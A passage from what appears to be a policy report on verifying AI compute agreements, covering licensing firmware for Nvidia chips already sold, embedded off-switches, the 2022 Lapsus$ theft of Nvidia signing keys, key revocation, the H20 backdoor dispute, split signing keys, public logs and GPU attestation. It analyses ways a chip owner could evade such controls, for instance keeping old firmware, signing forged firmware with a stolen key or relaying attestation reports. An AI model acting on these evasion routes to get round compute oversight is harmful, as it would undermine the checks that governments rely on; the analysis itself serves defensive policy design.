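Nvidia's customers download firmware from a support portal, as its *Version 1.0.0* release notes describe, and install it themselves. If Nvidia released licensing firmware, a customer who disliked the new rules could keep the old version. The old firmware's signature would remain valid, and rollback protection wouldn't block it because the minimum version number rises only when someone installs the update. Nvidia couldn't offer the new version to a chip with no network connection.

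The main weakness of firmware as a retrofit is that a chip kept offline before it gets the licensing firmware can go on working for as long as the hardware lasts. Once the chip has the firmware, keeping it offline doesn't help its owner, because the licence runs out anyway.

Some owners will have strong reasons to refuse the update. Whoever issues the licences can shut down the chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will find this concentration of power unacceptable. A government that accepted the update would have to consider that the issuer might shut down its data centers in a crisis.

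Petrie suggests that governments could order owners to update, make the update a condition of easier export approval for future purchases, or have chip makers tie it to the warranty. Vendors and treaty parties have a few more options:

| Lever | Who would probably comply | How an unwilling state could respond |
|---|---|---|
| New drivers that need the new firmware | Companies that want the latest software | Keep the old drivers or write its own |
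| Warranty and technical support | Companies that depend on the vendor for repairs | Do its own repairs |
| Contracts and national law | Companies that courts can reach | Protect its companies from foreign courts |
| Permission to buy more chips | Buyers who need imports | Buy from smugglers or make its own |
| Treaty duty, with inspectors present at installation | States that have declared their chips | Refuse entry or hide some chips |

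Tying driver updates and support to new firmware would be an effective way to get ordinary customers to install it. Nvidia's compatibility matrix already lists which drivers it supports with which firmware versions, and H100 owners who wanted confidential computing had to get newer firmware first. A licensing update could come with features or security fixes that customers want. But chips running the old driver and firmware could still train models, and a state that had prepared for a dispute could do without the new features.

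Conditions on export permission put more pressure on governments. CNAS (2024) recommends exempting chips with agreed security features from new export restrictions. A seller could extend this to old chips by requiring a buyer to update its existing ones before receiving more. The buyer would have little reason to comply once it had enough chips or could make good ones at home.

Only a treaty duty combined with inspection comes close to forcing an unwilling state to install the update. The duty makes refusal a violation, and inspectors can watch technicians load the file, then use attestation to check that the minimum version number has gone up. The work is manageable even for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which has about 12,500 eight-chip servers, because the GPUs in each server take only minutes to update and technicians can update many servers at once.

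If the state still refused, the parties could fall back on the rule in the draft treaty on superintelligence and require it to switch those chips off under supervision. The state would then have to accept the update or lose the use of every chip that inspectors knew about. It could still use chips they didn't know about without updating them.

The chip's designer also has to cooperate, because the chip accepts only firmware that the designer has signed. An agreement covering both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips would need both companies, and probably their governments, to take part. Petrie and Aarne point out that other components of an AI server, such as network cards, have their own firmware and often come from other manufacturers, so a reluctant chip designer couldn't block every possible rule.

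### Physical attacks and the off-switch built into the chip

After the update, the owner still has the chip and can try to tamper with it. Petrie acknowledges that the 2024 design is open to physical attacks, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That could be enough to discourage smuggling. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has a similarly modest aim for firmware features, which is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

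Whether firmware licensing is secure enough for a treaty depends on the opponent. O'Gara and colleagues, following CNAS, distinguish opponents who spend little on attacks, opponents who spend heavily but fear discovery, and opponents who spend heavily and don't care who finds out. Firmware licensing could plausibly work against the first group. It may deter the second if inspectors regularly check for tampering, since a state would have to alter thousands of chips without leaving traces. It is unlikely to stop a state that has openly abandoned the agreement, because inspections would no longer deter it and commercial chip security isn't designed to withstand an attacker with its resources.

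Petrie later accepted this criticism in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which describes the firmware design as the fastest option but warns that it may have single points of failure. An attacker who defeats any one of the startup check, the meter or the halting mechanism defeats the whole scheme.

The 2025 design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the die. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block's allowance is zero at power-on. The block generates a random number, the owner passes it to the authority, and the authority returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then counts down as the chip works. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working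 and the chip's results become useless.

An attacker would therefore have to defeat many blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose an attack works on any one block 99% of the time, and the attacker must defeat 1,000 blocks. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success on a whole chip is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The attempts would not be independent if all the blocks shared a design flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs, some based on different kinds of cryptography and some using none.

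Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. But a fault in the blocks could stop an honest owner's chip. The random numbers from one chip also come to about 10 kilobytes, and the operator of an isolated data center may worry that someone could smuggle secrets out in them. Nobody has built such a chip, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists embedded off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

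No one can add the blocks to a finished die, so their cost and strength hardly matter for chips already sold. The more recent *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises licences for offering only "on" and "off" and instead proposes new circuits that could slow a chip down by degrees, but these can't be added to a finished die either.

### How long each kind of change takes

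Estimates from 2026, based partly on conversations with semiconductor companies, differ greatly between layers:

| Layer | Time to prepare a change | Can it reach chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | One to two months, or a few weeks at best | Yes, if the owner installs it |
| Board | A few months to add a small controller, possibly much longer to change the memory | Only if technicians modify or replace the board |
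| Die | More than two years | No |

One to two months is probably too short for licensing firmware. In 2024, Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, with deployment possible within a year. The longer figure seems more realistic for code that people will attack, because a flawed release can remain useful to an attacker for years. These estimates also start only when a chip maker begins work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed hardware-enforced licensing as plausible but without a working prototype.

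A small extra controller on the board could do some things that licensing firmware can't, such as computing a fingerprint of the model weights sent to the chip. Weights that keep changing suggest training, since a model that only answers questions reuses the same ones. Manufacturers could add such a controller to new boards within months, but adding one to boards already in use would require opening the servers.

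The figure for the die is consistent with Petrie and Aarne's rough range of one to four years for changing all the leading designs. Nvidia plans to release its Feynman generation in 2028. A die change started in December 2026 that took slightly more than two years would be ready in early 2029, too late for the first Feynman chips, though later production runs might include it. Every Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chip, and some Feynman chips, would then be in the legacy stock.

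Work on firmware licensing would still be useful when the new chips arrived. Petrie designed the 2024 licences so that later hardware could use the same format, and the regulator could keep the same application process. Governments could therefore begin with existing chips and learn how often licences need renewing, how many applications a regulator can handle and how often the system stops an honest owner by mistake.

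## Trust in the vendor's signature and the 2022 theft from Nvidia

The security of a rule added by firmware update depends on keeping secret the private key that signs the update. A thief with a copy of Nvidia's key could sign firmware that omits the rule, and Nvidia's chips would accept it. Hackers stole two code-signing keys from Nvidia in 2022. Chip owners worry that a government could order Nvidia to sign firmware that spies on them or shuts down their chips. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over fears that someone could disable its chips remotely.

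### The 2022 break-in

The hackers belonged to a group called Lapsus$. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes it as a loose group based mainly in Britain and Brazil, with eight to ten known members in April 2022. Some members were teenagers. The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, received no evidence that the group worked for a state. The group often got into companies by buying stolen passwords or deceiving employees, and had little need for new hacking techniques.

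British police arrested one teenager, Arion Kurtaj, on January 24, 2022, and took his phones and laptops, according to the Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025). The break-in at Nvidia came a month later. Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* reports that Nvidia confirmed an incident on February 23. The company said the intruders had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information and begun leaking it online. It had no evidence of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

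A London jury found in 2023 that Kurtaj had hacked Nvidia and taken about a terabyte of data, according to Insurance Journal's *Lapsus$ Hacker Targeted Uber, Revolut, Grand Theft Auto Maker, London Jury Finds* (2023). The jury did not decide whether he was guilty, because a judge had found him unfit to plead. The Court of Appeal left the jury's findings in place.

The Board attributes the terabyte figure to the group and puts the amount released at about 150 gigabytes. The Board's text refers only to "a technology company", but its footnotes cite reports about Nvidia. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* lists more than 70,000 employee email addresses and scrambled passwords among the stolen data. Other hackers later unscrambled many of the passwords.

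Nvidia had limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. Lapsus$ also threatened to release confidential data unless the company issued an update that removed this limit, a demand that matters for AI agreements. When the threat failed, the hackers offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Board could not establish whether they made any money from it.

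Outsiders have already attacked Nvidia to remove a restriction on what its hardware could do. A restriction on training AI models would give much richer attackers a reason to do the same.

### Why Windows accepted expired certificates

The leaked files included two code-signing certificates. A certificate links a company's name to a public key, and Windows accepts it if an organisation that Windows trusts has vouched for the link. The leak also included the matching private keys, so anyone who downloaded the files could sign software in Nvidia's name. One certificate had been valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*.

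People began to misuse the stolen certificates within days. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022), dated March 5, reports that at least two programs that carried Nvidia's signature but weren't written by Nvidia had turned up in VirusTotal, a database of malware samples. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* adds that all the malware found in circulation used the older certificate, which had expired more than seven years before the theft.

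Windows normally rejects software signed with an expired certificate. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that software signed with a certificate issued after July 29, 2015 needs a timestamp as evidence that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid. To keep old devices working, Microsoft exempted drivers signed with certificates issued before that date. Windows therefore had no good way to distinguish a genuine 2012 Nvidia driver from malware signed with the same certificate in 2022.

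Nvidia strengthened its network, hired outside experts and told the police. Administrators could set Windows to block the stolen certificate, as Tom's Hardware notes, although a complete block would also stop any genuine old drivers that relied on it. Microsoft publicly described the group's methods later in March, and it helped some other targets stop attacks before the hackers stole anything.

The exception that let the old certificate keep working was made to accommodate older hardware. If an agreement makes similar exceptions so that old AI chips can keep running, a violator will look for ways to exploit those exceptions.

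### Driver certificates and firmware keys

The stolen certificates are for signing Windows software. They cannot be used to sign firmware for an H100, because the chip checks firmware against its own root of trust, not against the list of organisations that Windows trusts.

| | Driver certificate | Firmware key |
|---|---|---|
| What it signs | Software that runs on the server's CPU | Software that runs on the AI chip |
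| What checks the signature | The operating system | A security processor on the die |
| Where trust starts | A list that software updates can change | Keys fixed in the hardware |
| What a thief could do with it | Make malware look like an Nvidia driver | Load firmware without a rule |
| Who can cancel it | Microsoft or an administrator | The chip's vendor, if the chip has a spare key |

The published accounts contain no evidence that Lapsus$ took firmware keys. The Board named proprietary information and the two certificates as stolen, and Nvidia mentioned only login details and proprietary information. But if the group did take a terabyte, it released only about 15% of it, and the rest could include firmware keys.

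The hackers demanded an update from Nvidia, which is weak evidence that they lacked the signing key, since they would have had less need for the update if they could sign their own firmware. But they later claimed to have a way around the mining limit, and a stolen key is one of several things that could have made this possible.

Nvidia lost control of some of its signing keys in 2022 to a group with no known state support. The company may guard its firmware keys much better than it guarded these, which belonged to two expired certificates. But an intelligence agency would be a more capable thief, and would have good reason to keep a theft secret. The 2022 theft became public within days because the thieves wanted attention.

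### Why a stolen firmware key is hard to revoke

Revoking a key means making devices stop accepting it. In the Windows case, computer owners had good reason to install a block because they were the potential victims. Under an agreement on AI, a chip's owner may want to use the stolen key, and will then avoid any update that revokes it.

Revocation works only if the vendor's instruction reaches the chip and the chip permanently records that the old key is no longer valid. The chip also needs another key to trust from then on. If the owner keeps the chip offline, the instruction never arrives. If the owner has already installed forged firmware, the forger may have removed the code that records revocations.

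A chip with only one built-in key is even harder to secure after that key is stolen. Because the chip checks its firmware at every start, cancelling its only key would stop it from starting. The vendor would have to choose between leaving the stolen key valid and disabling every honest customer's chip.

Some chips, including the H100 NVL, have a way to retire keys, but nobody can add new ones after the chip leaves the factory. A chip made with four keys could keep working after three are retired. But if the vendor stores all four private keys in the same place, one break-in could expose them all.

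Rollback protection doesn't help against a stolen key, because the thief chooses the version number on the forged firmware. If the latest genuine release is version 21, the thief can sign a version 22.

Expiry dates don't help much either. A chip that has just started without a network connection has no reliable source for the date, because its owner can set the server's clock to any year.

Forged firmware could also spread much faster than physical tampering, because the same file works on every chip that accepts the stolen key. If all Hopper chips accept the same key, one theft could affect the more than 4 million that Nvidia has sold.

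Inspectors could still keep a list of approved firmware versions and treat any other version as a violation, even if its signature was valid. To do this, they would need to know that each chip exists and have a trustworthy report of the firmware it is running.

### The dispute over the H20

The other fear is about firmware that the vendor signs on purpose. It came up in a dispute over the H20, Nvidia's weaker Hopper chip for China.

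The US government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. In between, Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and provide supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device. In its statement, which TRT World also quotes, the regulator referred to the American proposals for tracking chips and added that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely.

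The regulator did not name the experts, so this is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them." Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against building such controls at all, on the grounds that a kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit.

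Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws that would have let people tamper with the system, and users distrusted it because it had an official way in. In the blog post, Nvidia accepts diagnostic and monitoring software if customers know about it and agree to it, but rejects hardware controls that the owner can't remove.

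The denial did not settle the matter in Beijing. By August 12, Chinese authorities had discouraged a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). (They may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chip makers.)

Even if Nvidia's denial is true, it covers only the chips as they are now, and the company's signing key lets it change what they do later. A Chinese buyer's H20 that has no kill switch today could get one from a future update that the buyer installs in good faith. The buyer can refuse updates, but then also goes without security fixes. A licensing update would make the buyer even more dependent on Nvidia.

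Events in late 2026 probably haven't reassured such buyers. Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it can locate its AI chips, according to the Greek journalist Βλαχάκης (2026) in *NVIDIA*. On November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove the location of the Nvidia data-center GPUs they rent out (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors, and quotes the company as calling the protection of US national security a core priority.

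In August 2025 Nvidia defended software that was optional and under the user's control, but 15 months later it made some of its software compulsory for a large group of customers. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Nvidia's policy may change again. None of this proves that Nvidia's chips have a backdoor, since finding a chip is different from controlling it and the providers know about the software.

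A government could also use its influence over a vendor to exempt itself from a rule. If an agreement relied on firmware that only Nvidia could sign, the US government might secretly order Nvidia to sign a version without the rule for American data centers, which hold most of the world's AI computing power. China could do the same with Huawei. The chips would accept the firmware as genuine, so no one would need to steal a key.

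### Keeping the key in secure hardware

The usual defence against theft is a hardware security module, a device that stores the private key and signs files internally. Staff send it a file and get back a signature, but never see the key. The 2022 thieves could publish Nvidia's old keys only because they found copies outside such a device.

A vendor can do this for chips it has already sold, because the signatures stay the same and the chips need no change. But a module protects the signing key only against copying. An intruder who takes over the signing system, or an employee with the right access, can still use the module to sign a malicious file. A vendor acting on a government's orders can use the module as normal.

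### Signatures from several parties

Requiring several parties to sign each firmware version would address both fears. If Nvidia, an American agency and a Chinese agency all had to sign, a thief would have to steal signing keys from all three, and neither government could secretly order a special version on its own.

The most obvious design puts a separate public key for each party into the chip. A vendor can do that on a new die, but chips already sold will keep accepting firmware that only the vendor has signed.

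Cryptography offers a way around this. Several parties can each hold a share of one private key and use their shares to make a single ordinary signature. The small RSA example from earlier shows how. The public key was (33, 3), the private key was 7, the file's hash was 4 and the signature was 16. Now split the private key into two shares, 3 and 4, which add up to 7:

- The first party computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31.
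- The second party computes 4⁴ = 256, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 25.
- Anyone can then multiply 31 by 25 to get 775, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, 16.

The result is the same signature Nvidia would have made alone, so the chip accepts it. Neither party has to reveal its share to the other. With real keys, neither party can make a valid signature from its own share alone.

More elaborate schemes accept any two of three shares. Suppose, as an invented example, that each party has a 5% chance of losing its share to thieves while the chips are in service. If the vendor alone holds the key, the risk is 5%. If two parties must both sign, it falls to 0.25%, and if any two of three can sign, it is about 0.7%. (This assumes that the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if all the parties bought the same flawed security module.)

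If the US and Chinese governments must both sign firmware, either can block an urgent security fix. If any two signatures from the United States, China and Nvidia are enough, nobody has a veto, but two allied parties can outvote the third. China is unlikely to accept an arrangement that lets the United States and Nvidia approve firmware over its objection, and the United States would not want to be outvoted either.

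For chips already sold, however, the biggest difficulty is that Nvidia has always had the complete key. It could split the key into shares in front of witnesses and destroy the original, but it could not prove that no copy remained in a backup or with an intelligence agency. With a new chip, the parties can avoid this problem by generating their shares together, so that nobody ever holds the whole key. That doesn't help with old chips, because their root of trust points to a key that Nvidia made alone.

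An update could add the other parties' public keys to the firmware and make the chip require their signatures before loading later stages. This would stop an outsider who had stolen only a key for those stages. It wouldn't stop whoever holds the root key, because they could sign a new first stage without the extra checks.

Splitting the key therefore helps protect old chips against future theft of the key. It would also make secret orders to the vendor harder to carry out, if the vendor had actually destroyed its copy. But it can't give a rival government strong assurance about chips whose root of trust is tied to one company. A government that needs such assurance would have to use monitoring equipment that doesn't rely on the chips.

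### Open firmware and public logs

If the vendor publishes its source code, a buyer who fears spying can have outside experts check it for hidden functions. The experts also need to confirm that the file on the buyer's chips came from that code. They can do this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. An expert in Beijing could then compile the code and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the file that Nvidia signed.

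This works for old chips because it changes only how the vendor publishes its firmware. But Nvidia would give up trade secrets, and publication would help attackers look for flaws. As a compromise, each government's experts could read and compile the code in a guarded room. Even then, a skilled programmer can disguise a backdoor as an ordinary bug, and the experts would learn nothing from the firmware about the circuits or the read-only code on the die.

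Open code also doesn't prevent the vendor from signing a second, secret version for one target. A public log is meant to expose that. The vendor enters the hash of every version it signs, and each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes or alters an entry, the hashes after it no longer match, and anyone who saved an earlier copy of the log can detect the change. Governments and researchers would keep copies and compare them, in case the vendor shows different logs to different people.

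The log protects owners who check it. Before installing an update, a Chinese data center could compute the file's hash, look for it in the log and refuse the file if it was missing. This requires no change to the chip, so it works for every chip already sold, provided the owner controls the installation and no intruder can install firmware remotely. If a government ordered Nvidia to sign a spying version of the firmware, Nvidia would have to either enter it in the log, where experts could examine it, or send out a file that owners who check the log would refuse.

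The log is much less useful against an owner who wants to cheat, because that owner will install forged firmware whether or not it is in the log. An old chip will load any firmware with a valid signature. A new chip could require proof that the firmware is in the log before starting. A firmware update could add that check to old chips, but a thief with the root key could remove it.

Old chips can therefore give an honest owner fairly good protection against the vendor, but they give a verifier much weaker protection against a dishonest owner who has the vendor's key. Inspectors can narrow the gap by having each declared chip report the hash of its firmware and looking up that hash in the log. This would expose forged firmware unless it could also make the chip report the hash of a genuine version.

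## What the confidential computing in current GPUs can prove

Millions of the AI chips already sold can report the hash of their firmware in a signed message. Nvidia built this ability into its Hopper GPUs and their successors as part of confidential computing. It designed confidential computing to help cloud companies sell computing to customers who have secrets to protect, but a verifier can also use some of its features.

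### Protecting customers from the cloud operator

Suppose a hospital rents a GPU from a cloud company to analyse patient records. The hospital can encrypt the records on disk and on the network, but the processor normally needs them in readable form while it works. At that point the cloud company, which controls the server, could read them.

With confidential computing, the server's CPU runs the hospital's software in a protected virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the cloud company's software can't read. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how Nvidia extends this protection to the GPU. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU set up a shared secret key and use it to encrypt the messages between them. They also number and sign each message, so the GPU can detect altered or resent messages. A spy who attaches a recording device to the connection between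 CPU and GPU would record only encrypted data.

A hospital that uses a cloud company's GPUs turns on confidential computing for its own benefit, to protect itself from the cloud company. Under an AI agreement, the party under suspicion is the prover, who owns the server and chooses what runs on it. A prover with something to hide can therefore leave confidential computing off.

Confidential computing also hides work from outsiders, including the verifier. In full confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs switch off their performance counters because someone could use them to infer what a customer is doing, which is what a verifier might want to do. Nvidia also doesn't guarantee that a protected machine will stay available, since a cloud company can always shut it down. A shutdown interrupts the customer's service without exposing any secrets, but it also stops the verifier from monitoring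 the chip, perhaps during a violation.

The most useful part for a verifier is attestation, which lets the customer check the machine before sending it any secrets.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a verifier wants to check a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. Intel (2026) documents the procedure for its own attestation service, which works with Nvidia's:

1. The verifier's software sends the server a new random number, so that the owner can't answer with an old report.
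2. Each GPU measures its firmware, which means computing hashes of it.
3. The GPU signs the measurements and the random number with a private key. According to Nvidia, this key is fused into the chip at manufacture, and no software or firmware can read it.
4. The GPU driver supplies the signed reports. Intel's client software collects them, along with certificates that link each GPU's key to Nvidia, and sends them to Intel's service, which forwards them to Nvidia's attestation service.
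5. Nvidia's service checks the signatures, the random number and the certificates, including whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built that version of the firmware.
6. Nvidia's service returns the details for each GPU and one overall result, pass or fail, and Intel's service passes them on.

Intel's sample of a passing result gives each GPU's model and 48-digit identity number. It also lists the driver version (590.48.01) and the firmware version (97.00.D9.00.35), and confirms that secure boot is on and debugging is off. If somebody had changed one bit of the measured firmware, its hash would have matched no reference value and the GPU would have failed.

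Intel recommends checking the CPU at the same time as the GPU, because software running on the CPU gives the GPU its instructions. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine, and Intel's service combines the CPU and GPU results. One request can cover eight GPUs, so checking a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take 12,500 requests, which computers can easily handle.

The verifier depends on Nvidia throughout. Intel offers a version that checks the GPU evidence locally, but it still downloads the reference values and the list of revoked certificates from Nvidia. A government that distrusts Nvidia could have its own experts approve firmware versions and compare the hashes, but it would still have to trust Nvidia that a given key belongs to a real GPU.

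### What a pass leaves open

If the hardware is sound, passing an attestation check proves that a genuine GPU with a particular identity number was running known firmware when it responded. This is enough to check a chip against a registry of declared chips. Attestation could also confirm remotely that an owner has installed licensing firmware, provided the vendor publishes reference values for that firmware.

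A pass says much less about what the owner is doing:

- **Location.** The report contains no location, and a GPU can answer from anywhere with a network connection.
- **Amount of computing.** A GPU that has trained a model for 90 days and one that has sat idle can produce the same report, apart from the random number.
- **Content of the work.** The GPU reports its firmware and driver, but not the model or the data. The CPU's report can identify the software that started in the virtual machine, which still doesn't reveal what data the software later received.
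- **Other chips nearby.** If 10,000 GPUs in a building pass, the result contains no hint of another 2,000 in the next room.

A pass also applies only to the moment of the check. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software runs these checks daily or on demand. Between checks, an owner could restart a GPU with different firmware, as long as the chip accepted the firmware's signature and version number.

A missing report is also ambiguous, because an ordinary failure can cause one. Intel warns that its service returns an error if Nvidia's is slow or unavailable. An agreement would need to allow for such failures without letting a prover use them as a regular excuse.

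### Which chips have these features

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with Hopper, so the A100 lacks it, though A100s with the external security chip can attest to their firmware.

The later generations differ mainly in how many GPUs they can protect together. A protected virtual machine can use a single H100 or a server of eight. Nvidia says that attestation in the eight-GPU mode covers the GPUs and the four switches that connect them, but that the GPUs don't encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the fast link between them. Blackwell adds that encryption. VentureBeat reports that its successor, Vera Rubin, extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

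| Chips | Confidential computing | Largest protected group | Encrypted links between accelerators | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | No | None | No | Firmware only, on cards with the external chip |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | 8 GPUs | No | GPUs and, in eight-GPU mode, switches |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | 8 GPUs | Yes | GPUs |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | 72 GPUs | Yes | GPUs, with work on attesting the whole rack |
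| Google TPUs | Built or announced | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Huawei AI chips | Built or announced | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AMD accelerators | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon AI chips | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The entries for Google and Huawei come from Baker and colleagues, who name both among the chip designers that have built or announced some version of confidential computing. Their examples don't include AMD or Amazon. (AMD's CPUs do have confidential computing and can host protected Nvidia GPUs, but that says nothing about AMD's own accelerators.)

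*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory and that Blackwell does. These gaps matter little to a hospital that is mainly worried about the cloud company's software, but they matter more when the opponent is a state that can attach equipment to the links inside its own servers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't yet work for jobs that use several of them. Nvidia's documentation shows that this was out of date by August 2025. But eight GPUs, or even 72, is still tiny compared with the clusters that train leading models.

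The A100's limitations matter little because Ampere chips are a small part of the stock. The other chip designers, especially Google, are a bigger problem. An agreement that relied on attestation would need much better information about Google's TPUs.

### Why Nvidia's fleet service does not attest the H100

Nvidia's documents seem inconsistent about whether the H100 supports attestation. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software supports Hopper, the H100's architecture, but the company's announcement offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. However, Intel lists the H100 as supported for attestation, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure as the same on Hopper.

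Nvidia probably left Hopper out because the H100 can attest only as part of confidential computing, while the fleet service is meant for GPUs in ordinary use. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, told a conference that the company's attestation was "born from Confidential Computing" on Hopper, and described fleet monitoring as one of the new uses Nvidia was extending it to. Nvidia's announcement gives no reason for leaving Hopper out, so this explanation is an inference.

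A verifier who wants reports from an H100 may first have to get its owner to switch the server to confidential mode. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists the server's requirements, including a CPU with its own confidential computing features and software that can manage protected virtual machines. The GPU also needs recent enough firmware. According to Nvidia, the owner must configure every GPU in the server for confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine.

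Enabling confidential computing on a server with a suitable CPU takes a software update. Other servers need a new CPU, and perhaps a new circuit board to hold it. The 4.3 million Hopper chips that Nvidia had sold by October 2025 would fill about 540,000 eight-GPU servers, and it is unclear how many of those have a suitable CPU.

Confidential mode also slows some work down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs with the mode on and off on one server of eight B200s. Answering users' questions was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software and 30–40% slower with some standard settings. Training on all eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, which would stretch a 90-day run to about 100 days. The training delay came entirely from encrypting traffic between the GPUs, which did arithmetic as fast as before.

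Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, so the overhead for a large cluster could be quite different. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) had already identified encrypted traffic between GPUs as a bottleneck in an emulated system. Hopper's eight-GPU mode avoids this overhead by leaving NVLink unencrypted.

### Extending attestation to training runs

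Many proposed rules concern how a company trained a model, which ordinary attestation doesn't cover. Baker and colleagues suggest workload certificates, in which chips sign a statement that certain code and data produced a certain model.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype built with one H100 and an Intel CPU. The training program runs in a protected virtual machine, and the CPU's report includes a hash of that machine's software, so the verifier knows which program ran. The program hashes the training data, the settings and the finished model. The CPU then signs these hashes, and the evidence also includes the GPU's own attestation.

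Large training datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the program has to fetch records from an ordinary disk, in random order, and the owner could swap some of them during the run. To detect this, the prototype hashes each record as it arrives, multiplies the hashes together, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Suppose three records have the hashes 2, 3 and 5, and the program divides by 7. In any order, the product is 30 and the remainder is 2. If the owner replaces the last record with one whose hash is 4, the product is 24 and the remainder is 3, so the verifier can tell that the data changed. The prototype itself divides by a prime number of about 617 digits, and it hashes each record together with its position in the dataset so that the owner can't secretly rearrange the records.

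The measurements added little time. For GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, they took up 0.014% of the total time when the data fitted in protected memory and 5.61% when the program read it from disk. For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, they took up at most 2.27%. These percentages exclude any slowdown from confidential mode itself, because the machine used for comparison was already running in that mode.

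Each GPT-2 run took about seven hours on one GPU. A 90-day run on 10,000 H100s would use more than three million times as many GPU-hours. The prototype therefore shows that the method works on hardware already sold, but not that it works at the scale an agreement would need to cover. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

Verifying a large run would require some way to link its servers. With 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, the verifier would receive reports on 12,500 groups of eight, but no proof of which groups worked on the same model. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encrypted connections to verify which chips form a cluster. If every chip had to attest before receiving the network key, a chip outside the declared group couldn't join. Nertney and Gilson mention a version of confidential computing for several Vera Rubin machines, but they list binding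 separate components into one trusted system as a problem the industry hasn't yet solved. Without that binding, a dishonest owner could relay a report from a genuine component somewhere else.

The certificates also have to cover every job. A company could obtain valid certificates for ten permitted runs, then switch off confidential mode and do an eleventh. Baker and colleagues propose firmware that the owner can't disable and that makes a certificate for every job. The verifier could then check that the certificates and recorded idle time account for all the available GPU-hours. No current Nvidia GPU makes such certificates. A firmware update might add this feature to old chips, if their owners installed it.

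Even a complete set of certificates contains only hashes, and a verifier can't tell from a hash whether the data or model breaks a rule. To check that, the prover and verifier could agree on a test program and run it inside a protected virtual machine that outputs only "pass" or "fail", which would keep the prover's model and the verifier's test questions secret from each other. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety evaluations of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. A prover might still disguise forbidden data or submit a harmless model in place of the real one, which Baker and colleagues treat as an open research problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise concludes that attesting to workloads to the standard an agreement would require still needs research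 and development.

### Checking training on GPUs without confidential computing

Two prototypes from September 2026 avoid the need for a trusted GPU, which could make them useful for A100s and for other companies' chips.

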